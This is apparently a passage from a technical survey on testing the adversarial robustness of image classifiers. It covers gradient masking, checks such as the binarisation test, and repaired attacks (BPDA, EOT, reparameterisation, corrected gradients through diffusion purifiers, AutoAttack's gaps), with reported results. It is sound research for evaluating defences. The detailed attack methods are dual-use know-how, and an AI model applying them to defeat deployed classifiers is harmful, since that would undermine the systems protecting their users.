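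| Defence | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, real gradient | 79.20 | 79.06 | 78.92 | 79.18 | 77.84 |
| Hyperprior, random vector | 79.20 | 79.10 | 79.22 | 78.74 | 76.58 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14 | 19.60 | 7.68 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02 | 36.92 | 19.22 | 6.46 | 1.30 |

At the two largest budgets, the random vector did slightly better than the real gradient.

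Both attacks would also fail against a truly robust classifier, so this result alone doesn't prove that Hyperprior is vulnerable. Räber and colleagues proved it by training a second network to imitate the compression model and attacking with the imitation's gradients instead of the original's, which cut accuracy at 4/255 to 0.98%. Hyperprior also showed two of the warning signs. Its accuracy hardly changed as the budget grew, and a black-box attack that ignored the purifier reduced accuracy to 48.76%, while ten-step white-box PGD left it at 78.84%.

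Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR, another compression model, is different. Its user can adjust realism, meaning how closely the reconstructed images resemble natural ones as a group. At high realism, the model fills in plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, which may cover the adversarial change. Raising the realism increased accuracy at 4/255 from 7.68% to 19.22%.

Räber and colleagues' best evidence that this gain is real comes from the attacks with substitute gradients. A ten-step attack on high-realism CRDR at 4/255 left 35.88% accuracy with the true gradient and 47.62% when it used an imitation network instead, so the true gradient was useful to the attacker. They also plotted the loss surface. Its standard deviation was 0.3343 at low realism and 0.3156 at high realism, so the extra realism had not made the surface rougher. Both values were about six times as high as for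 the classifier alone (0.0544), and they accept that some masking may affect both versions.

High realism also raises accuracy on clean images, which explains part of the gain. But at 4/255 the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version, so a substantial difference remains.

Their argument that a model's robustness at small budgets is probably genuine if it fails at large ones is less convincing. A curvature artefact misleads an attack only close to the image, so an attack with a larger budget and longer steps can jump past it.

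CRDR provides only modest robustness. When Räber and colleagues added it to 11 already robust classifiers, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Testing the attack on a classifier with a known weakness

When an attack fails, the tester usually doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove this doubt by building a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example within the budget. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last. For each test image, their binarisation test then works as follows:

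1. Draw random points around the image. The inner points lie well within the budget, and the boundary points lie at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$.
2. Run the image and all the points through the original layers.
3. Train a new linear last layer to give the image and the inner points one label and the boundary points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Scale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as those of the original network. Very large or small logits can defeat a weak attack by themselves, as they did in defensive distillation.
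5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier.

Every boundary point is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so a sound attack should always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. They also run a random attack that tries about as many points as the real attack, because the test isn't informative if random guessing can pass it.

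Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which had flaws, and it flagged 11. Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before. In the evaluation of one of these two, the attack found the planted adversarial example only 4% of the time. They then discovered a bug that left the network's batch normalisation adjusting itself during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

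The other unbroken defence included a detector, which rejects suspicious images. The test for this defence has two parts. In the first, the planted examples are ones that the detector accepts, and in the second, the attack has to find examples that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one part but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

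Two of the flawed evaluations passed the binarisation test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't expose this error because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

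The tester can make the test harder by adding inner points or easier by adding boundary points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that the random attack does much worse. Being able to adjust the difficulty gives a defence's designer some freedom to make a weak attack pass, and the comparison with the random attack is the main protection against that.

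An example from Zimmermann and colleagues shows why the test should be hard. Three attacks on the same defence reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test was made harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer of the planted examples, while the strongest still found them all.

A failed test doesn't show how much a better attack would lower the accuracy. For four of the 13 defences, even the improved attacks that broke them failed the test. A pass doesn't guarantee a good attack either, since real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The standard version of the test also requires a linear last layer, so models without one need their own variant.

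### Indicators recorded during the attack

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the attack as it runs. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average very close to the image | EOT |
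| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving noticeably when the attack stops | More steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack all parts of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the attack's loss function |

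To measure instability, they draw $s = 100$ random points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 and compare the loss $L_i$ at each with the loss $L_0$ at the image:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The indicator for incomplete optimisation tracks the best loss found so far and triggers if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.

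The tester computes the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, because an attack with missing or unstable gradients would waste computing time. The next three indicators use records from the full attack. If the attack fails without triggering any of the indicators, the tester runs it on ten images with no limit on perturbation size, which checks for one of the 2018 warning signs.

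Silent success is a common programming fault. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They tried the indicators on seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and every original evaluation triggered at least one. For k-WTA, repairing the attack lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. The accuracy of an ensemble of networks, which its designers had tested with only ten PGD steps, fell from 48% to 0% with 100 steps. No indicator triggered for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy.

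The unconstrained attack is the hardest of the six indicators to interpret. On each of six other published models, it failed on between two and ten of the ten images, and no other indicator triggered. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong, because the loss far from an image may be a poor guide even if the gradient is useful within 8/255. The failure is a good reason to try another loss function, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracies are wrong.

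The indicators may also miss curvature artefacts. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 is an average change of about 0.00002 per pixel value, roughly a hundredth of the width of the artefact in the one-dimensional example. The loss changes very little over that distance, so the instability indicator probably wouldn't trigger. Neither would the gradient indicator, probably, because the gradient isn't zero. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

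### A defence that passed all five checks

Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that their five signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that nevertheless treated the list as a sufficient test. They found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, learns how strong the noise should be, and combines it with adversarial training. According to the paper that introduced it, the defence shows none of the five signs.

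Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.60%. But when the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than with no noise. Under EOT, all five versions of the defence that they tried on ResNet-50 were less accurate than the noiseless network, at both 2/255 and 4/255. A transformer showed the same pattern on all 1,000 classes, though the differences were smaller.

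The checks missed this because the noise only partly spoiled the gradient. PGD without averaging left 60.60% accuracy and FGSM left 71.24%, so the iterative attack still beat the single-step one, as it should. Because the warning signs compare an attack with cruder methods, they can miss masking that weakens the attack by 16 percentage points but still leaves it stronger than those methods.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the five checks and didn't repeat them all on their own networks. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checks, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

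### What a clean result allows a tester to claim

An attack that passes all these checks shows none of the known faults, but the model may still have masked gradients. The measured accuracy remains an upper bound on the true value, although there is more reason to think the two are close. Passing the checks certainly doesn't show that the model is robust.

A high success rate for an automatic check doesn't make its clean results reliable. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a screening tool was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure leaves out the masked models the tool failed to flag, which produce the misleading clean results.

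Several papers from 2026 still conclude too much from these signs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) claim that kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, are naturally more robust than neural networks. To check for masking, they used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the model at nearby points. SPSA was generally weaker than the white-box attack, and they took this as confirmation that the gradients were sound. But both attacks rely on the local slope of the loss, so both are likely to fail if the loss is flat or misleading near the image. Comparing the white-box attack with one that doesn't depend on the slope would give much stronger evidence.

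Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, present a module that rescales a network's activations. They argue that it doesn't obfuscate gradients, because attacks succeed more often with more steps and larger budgets, and because the black-box attack is the weakest. But on CIFAR-10, adding the module to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, and only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. About two-thirds of the apparent gain disappeared, which suggests more caution about their claim. The module also uses random noise, and if the noise stays on after training, the attacker should average the gradients.

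Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in on-off pulses. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy score by 92.0%, but oddly, a stronger attack with 100 steps lowered it by only 89.4%. Kang and Baek deny that masking is the cause. Their evidence is that adversarial examples made on other models had little effect and that attacks with more steps removed more detections. They acknowledge that they didn't run the full AutoAttack suite or any query-based attacks.

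Their own figures contain another warning sign. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of the detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, where the stronger attack removed 89.0%. This doesn't prove masking, because the attack tries to reduce the detector's total confidence in the objects it finds, not the number of detections. But it suggests that ten-step PGD was working badly at the larger budget.

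*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a paper on a quantum version of the attention mechanism, applies four checks to each network it audits. PGD must succeed with a very large budget, SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD, PGD must beat a random change, and the loss must not fall as the budget grows. Passing all four is necessary for a claim of robustness but not sufficient.

All 50 evaluations passed, but each check used only one image per evaluation. The check on growing budgets was also bound to pass, because the reported loss at each budget is the highest found at that budget or any smaller one. In the separate PGD runs used to produce those figures, the loss rose steadily with the budget in 35 of 40 distinct cases.

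## White-box tests: restoring a useful gradient

When the checks suggest that an attack failed because of a misleading gradient, the tester has to repair the attack and run it again. This is usually possible in a white-box test, because the tester can read the defence's code and see what spoils the gradient. If a component has no useful derivative, the tester substitutes one. If the defence is random, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws, and if it runs a long loop of calculations, the tester may need a way around the loop. Curvature artefacts and saturated outputs come from the trained weights, so for these the tester changes the attack's starting point, step size or loss function.

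### BPDA with the identity as substitute

Many defences run the image through a preprocessor $g$ before an ordinary classifier $f$ labels it. JPEG compression is a typical preprocessor. It rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation gives the attacker nothing. But a compressed picture looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the function that returns its input unchanged (the identity) has a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

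$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

This is the simplest form of BPDA. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Compress the current image with the real preprocessor.
2. Run the classifier on the compressed image and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate as far as the compressed image and stop there.
4. Use that gradient to take a PGD step from the uncompressed image, then project the result back into the budget.

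In the 2018 study this was enough to defeat JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which stores each pixel value with fewer levels.

The identity is a good choice if the preprocessor barely changes a clean picture, which a tester can measure in a few minutes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several preprocessors with the identity and found that blurring filters and JPEG compression stayed close to it. Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model, made larger and more structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA with the identity was much less effective against them. The tester can instead train a network to imitate such a preprocessor and use the imitation's derivative, as Räber and colleagues did with Hyperprior.

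BPDA can also help when every operation in the defence has a derivative. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They trained only the denoiser, using adversarial examples, a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination was 91% accurate on clean images and 88% accurate under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. It contained no rounding or randomness, and the denoiser had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. Because the denoiser hardly altered the images, Boytsov and colleagues left it out of the backward pass, and the attack then reduced accuracy to 0% in ten steps.

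### BPDA with a smooth substitute

Thermometer encoding turns one number into ten, so the identity can't stand in for it. The general form of BPDA allows any differentiable substitute for the troublesome layer. For the encoding $\tau$, with $l$ levels and $k$ running from 1 to $l$, Athalye and colleagues chose

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For a pixel at 0.66 and ten levels, the real encoding and the substitute are:

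| Level $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real encoding $\tau(x)_k$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitute $\hat\tau(x)_k$ | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the substitute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2018 paper gives the relation between the two as $\tau(x)_k = \mathrm{floor}(\hat\tau(x)_k)$, but the floor must be a mistake for the ceiling. Every entry of the substitute is below 1, so rounding down would give ten zeros, while rounding up gives the correct six ones and four zeros. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slope of the substitute.

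The attacker feeds the real encoding, 1111110000, into the network and backpropagates to these ten inputs. Suppose the derivative of the loss is 0.3 with respect to the fifth input, -0.1 with respect to the sixth, and 0 with respect to the first four. The attacker multiplies each derivative by the corresponding slope and adds the results, which gives $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The sum is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel.

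This gradient is only a rough guide. If the pixel rises past 0.7, the seventh input changes, but the calculation ignored that input because the substitute's slope there is zero. With a budget of 0.031, the pixel can only move between 0.629 and 0.691, where its encoding stays the same, although a pixel at 0.68 could reach 0.711 and switch on the seventh input. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 56% of them lie within reach of one of the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent because each step is inexact.

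The attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass. If it were also used on the forward pass, the network would receive 0.06 where it normally receives 1. The network never saw such inputs in training, so its loss and gradients there would be a poor guide to the real model. The attacker might also produce an image that fools the smooth version but not the real one. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the layer in both directions, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it only on the backward pass.

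### Averaging over a defence's randomness

If a defence transforms the image at random, one gradient describes only one outcome. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all outcomes. EOT uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

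Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are random transformations that the attacker draws afresh at every step.

Take one pixel whose average gradient is 1, with random noise of standard deviation 5 on top. PGD uses only the sign. A single sample is positive if the noise is above −1, and for normally distributed noise the probability of that is 58%. Averaging $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$:

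| Samples averaged | Standard deviation of the mean | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

If the signal is half as strong, the tester needs four times as many samples for the same reliability. Each step needs its own samples, so 100 steps with 100 samples each take 10,000 gradient calculations per image. In practice the tester raises $n$ until the measured accuracy stops falling.

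Not every random defence needs this treatment. Boytsov and colleagues attacked ensembles that pick one of three networks at random for every query. When the three shared an architecture and had ordinary training, plain PGD left only a few per cent accuracy, because an example that fooled one network usually fooled the others. When the architectures differed and the networks had adversarial training, plain PGD left 64% to 67%. That was well above the 30% to 52% that the individual networks averaged when attacked alone. AutoAttack with averaged gradients brought the ensembles down to between 29% and 47%. (They added a black-box attack to that run, so averaging may not deserve all the credit.)

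An attack can also combine these repairs. Total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills them in again, is both random and non-differentiable. So is image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues attacked both defences by using BPDA for each gradient and EOT to average the results.

### Reparameterisation

Some preprocessors run a search with hundreds of steps, and differentiating through all of them makes the gradient vanish or explode. Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the search at all. Instead of changing the image directly, the attacker writes it as $x = h(z)$ and changes $z$. The function $h$ must be differentiable, and the preprocessor must leave its outputs alone:

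$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The defended model then computes $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$. The loop has dropped out, and the attacker only has to differentiate through $f$ and $h$.

Suppose a defence takes a pair of numbers and searches, in a hundred small steps, for the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker writes the input as $h(z) = (\cos z, \sin z)$, which is always on the circle. The search then leaves the input unchanged, so the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to $z$.

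The method also needs some output of $h$ that lies within the budget and fools the classifier. In the attack on Defense-GAN, $h$ was the defence's own generator. Athalye and colleagues first searched for the $z$ whose output $h(z)$ was closest to the original image, and started the attack there to keep the initial distortion small.

Reparameterisation suits defences that move every input onto a set of pictures the attacker can generate directly. It fails if the preprocessor changes those pictures, as Defense-GAN's did because its search was imperfect. The tester should therefore run each finished adversarial example through the complete defence. If the preprocessor changes the pictures enough to restore the right label, BPDA is the natural alternative.

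### Starting points, steps and budgets

Many attacks fail for simpler reasons, such as where they start. An attack that starts at the original image starts inside any curvature artefact around it. A random start can avoid the artefact, which is why R+FGSM beat a plain gradient step on the Inception v3 network. In the one-dimensional example, a random start works about half the time, so ten independent restarts would all fail only about once in 1,000 attempts. The tester keeps the restart with the highest loss, or any restart that changes the label.

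The step size and the number of steps need to be chosen together. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 0.5/255, ten steps cover less than two-thirds of the distance to the edge. With very long steps, a pixel value may jump between the two edges of the budget without settling. A sensible procedure is to try several step sizes and double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The attacks in the 2018 study needed at least 100 steps, so a result from 10 or 20 is only preliminary.

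If the loss surface is rough within the budget, starting with a larger radius can help. For a budget of 8/255, the attacker might run PGD with a radius of 24/255, project the result into 16/255 and continue from there, then do the same with 8/255. The first stage can find a direction in which the loss clearly rises, and the later stages look for an adversarial example closer to the original image. Only the last stage counts towards robust accuracy, because the earlier ones allow perturbations larger than the budget.

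### Zero gradients and the choice of loss

None of these adjustments reliably helps if the gradient is exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* shows that this can happen in undefended networks, using models that decide whether a voter has marked the bubble next to a candidate's name. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. On a ResNet-20 trained on clear examples, the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 images. On a small convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear classifier's gradient was never zero on these bubbles.

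They traced the cause by hand with two similar pictures of marks, A and B. The ResNet-20's two logits were 49.218 and −48.582 for A, and 18.516 and −18.059 for B. The softmax gives the wrong label a probability of about $e^{-97.8}$, or $3 \times 10^{-43}$, for A and about $10^{-16}$ for B. The usual 32-bit format stores numbers at full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$, so for A the computer returned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. These match the true label, which made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. The format can hold numbers down to about $10^{-45}$ at reduced precision, and software that kept these smaller numbers would have avoided the zero for A, though not for much larger logits. For B, the gradient was tiny but not zero, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

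Graphics cards often make this worse by using a less precise number format for convolutions. A random start doesn't reliably fix the problem either, because the researchers found zero gradients so often that the attack may reach another one after its first step.

The better repair is a loss that avoids the softmax. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, works on the logits $z$:

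$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the true label's logit minus the largest other logit. The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as distillation roughly does, scales both parts equally, so the loss stays the same.

A ballot classifier has only two labels and so no third-largest logit. The researchers kept just the numerator:

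$$L(x, y) = -(z_y - z_{\text{other}})$$

For picture A this difference is −97.8, and its gradient, $\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y$, involves no exponentials. Dropping the denominator removes the protection against rescaled logits, but this caused no trouble in the experiments.

They then compared the two losses using APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on 500 marks and 500 blanks. These are the accuracies in percent. "Clear" means the training data contained only plainly marked or blank bubbles, and "mixed" means it also contained ambiguous marks.

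| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Modified DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear | Modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
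| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, mixed | Modified DLR | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the first ResNet-20 appeared to become more accurate as the budget grew, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. The second appeared perfectly accurate even when the attacker could replace every pixel. Changing the loss eliminated both implausible results.

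The second network also shows that masking and robustness can occur together. Even the repaired attack found no adversarial examples at 8/255, so the cross-entropy result, though wrong for large budgets, may have been right for small ones.

### What AutoAttack covers

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines several of these repairs in one standard test. It runs APGD with cross-entropy and again with DLR, so a saturated softmax alone shouldn't defeat it. It also runs FAB, a gradient attack that seeks the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The user has no step sizes to tune, which removes a common source of weak results. Talluri reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models, they measured lower accuracy than before for all but one, often by over 10 percentage points.

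However, a fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It deals with losses that have several terms, where one term's gradient can outweigh the others and push the attack in a poor direction.

With the denoiser that Boytsov and colleagues built, the ResNet-18 kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack's gradient attacks. These include FAB, which its designers had presented as resistant to gradient masking. Square Attack, the only gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 1% on its own. Without it, this standard test would have badly overestimated the defence's robustness.

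Randomness in a defence can remove that protection. AutoAttack has a separate version for random defences, called "rand", which leaves out Square Attack and runs only APGD, with one start and gradients averaged over 20 samples. If those gradients are masked, their average is masked too. If a user runs the standard version on a random defence, the program prints a warning that suggests "rand", but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss.

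Boytsov and colleagues combined three models into a random ensemble, each with a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network. They ran the rand version and added Square Attack themselves. These are the accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images, in percent, after each attack in turn, at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | No attack | APGD and other gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Attack that ignores the denoiser |
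|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

The last attack used the same idea as BPDA with the identity: it computed adversarial examples on the classifiers without their denoisers, then tested them on the complete model. The ensemble's 90.8% would have far exceeded the 71.1% of the best model then on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, though RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models.

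This failure occurred only when masking and randomness were combined. AutoAttack worked well on the ensembles without denoisers. A tester can therefore use AutoAttack as a baseline for an ordinary deterministic network, but a model with a preprocessor, a detector or any randomness also needs an attack designed for it.

### Wrong gradients through diffusion purifiers

Sometimes a useful gradient exists, but the attack code computes it incorrectly. Diffusion purifiers are a prominent example. They add noise to the input, then remove it in many small steps using a network trained on natural images. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change, and the denoising is meant to restore a natural image for the classifier.

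Backpropagating through all these steps takes more memory than a graphics card usually has. Some testers used approximations, and others used checkpointing, which stores only the picture at each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. *DiffAttack* (2023) claims that AutoAttack fails against these purifiers because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and the large amount of randomness. It therefore adds a loss that disrupts the denoising. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that AutoAttack's rand version was sometimes weaker than the standard one against these defences, and recommends exact gradients with EOT.

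Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that the supposedly exact gradients had errors too. They list five faults in earlier attack code:

- Testers averaged too few random samples, partly because the standard tools processed them one at a time.
- Rounding made the backward pass evaluate the denoising network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- The backward pass didn't always reuse the forward pass's random noise. This matters for guided purifiers, which compare the emerging picture with the original input and steer the denoising accordingly.
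- The code left out the part of the gradient that runs through this guidance. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so its derivative is a second derivative, which standard software doesn't compute unless told to.
- The code for one attack, DiffHammer, contained a faulty version of a published approximation.

Kassis and colleagues wrote a corrected module and repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. With the usual protocol, which purifies the final adversarial example once, DiffPure's accuracy fell from the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues had reported to 48.05%. The accuracy of GDMP, a guided purifier, fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps, compared with up to 100 in earlier work.

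These drops are less conclusive than they look. The new tests used 256 images, so each result has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the five-point drop for GDMP could partly be chance. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier re-evaluation that also used PGD with EOT and full gradients and measured the robustness of diffusion purification at around 46.84%. If the set-ups are comparable, that attack was already about as strong as the corrected one.

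The evidence is better where Kassis and colleagues ran the same attacks with old and new gradients. One of them, DiffHammer, came from Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*. They argue that averaging over all purifications can mislead EOT, and their attack concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable. The comparison used a stricter protocol with ten purifications at each attack step, where a single wrong label counted as a success. These are the accuracies in percent:

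| Attack | DiffPure, earlier code | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, earlier code | GDMP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 37.70 | 3.91 |
| DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 27.54 | 7.81 |

Ordinary AutoAttack with corrected gradients reduced accuracy to 17.19% and 7.03%. BPDA, using the identity for the backward pass, reduced it only to 32.81% and 27.73%, so the exact gradient was well worth the extra computation here.

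The strict protocol exaggerates how often a single classification fails. With ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps, an image has as many as 1,000 chances to fail. If each purification failed 0.1% of the time, the attack would succeed on about 63% of images. Kassis and colleagues reply that a real attacker can often resubmit the same input, for instance to a spam filter. They also tested a version of the defence that takes a majority vote over ten purifications. Under AutoAttack with corrected gradients, this version kept 39.45% accuracy for DiffPure and 16.8% for GDMP, which is a fairer measure of how often the defence fails.

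Kassis and colleagues conclude that the special attacks have no advantage once the gradients are correct. For majority voting this is mostly true. DiffHammer beat AutoAttack by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and did clearly worse on GDMP. Under the strict protocol, however, it beat AutoAttack by 18 images on DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so Wang and colleagues may still be partly right.

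The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance gradient cannot trace the loss back to the image. Its published accuracy with one classifier was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and, with 128 samples, measured an accuracy of 2.73% under the strict protocol and 25.78% with majority voting. A tester can catch such errors by changing the input slightly while holding the random noise fixed, then comparing the measured change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient.

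### Taking the worst result for each image

A thorough test runs several attacks, with different losses, starts and substitutes, because no single attack is best on every image. In the ballot study, cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR on the VGG-16 network at 16/255, although it failed on nearly half the images at 255/255. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack's result for each image and averaging over the images.

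Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ images, the figure to report is on the left:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} c_a(x)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the best single attack, which can be much higher than the robust accuracy. Suppose that one attack fools the model on 400 of 1,000 images and another on 350, including 150 that the first one missed. Accuracy under the best single attack is 60%, but the two attacks together fool the model on 550 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 45%.

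With a randomised defence, taking the worst of many results can count lucky draws as successful attacks. To avoid this, the tester should first choose the strongest example for each image, then measure how often it fools the defence on fresh random draws.

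## Black-box tests: attacking without the model's gradient

A black-box attack can succeed even if the tester doesn't know what spoils the gradient, which they would need to work out to repair a white-box attack. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by using another model's gradient or by comparing the target's outputs at inputs some distance apart. If this works better than the white-box attack, the white-box result overstated the target's robustness.

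### Transfer from another model

A transfer attack takes one query per image if the attacker already has a second model, called the source, for the same task. Training a substitute to serve as the source, as Papernot and colleagues did, takes many queries beforehand.

The standard example is the adversarially trained Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues had expected it to resist black-box attackers, because it resisted single-step attacks and because multi-step examples transferred poorly between models. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tested this by computing single-step examples on five ImageNet networks and trying each set on all five. The figures below are the percentages of 10,000 images for which the target network's top prediction was wrong, at a perturbation budget of 16/256. "Adv." marks the adversarially trained networks, and an attack is white-box when the source and target are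 the same network.

| Target | From Inception v4 | From Inception v3 | From Inception v3 adv. | From Inception ResNet v2 | From Inception ResNet v2 adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Inception v3 | 43.8 | 69.6 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
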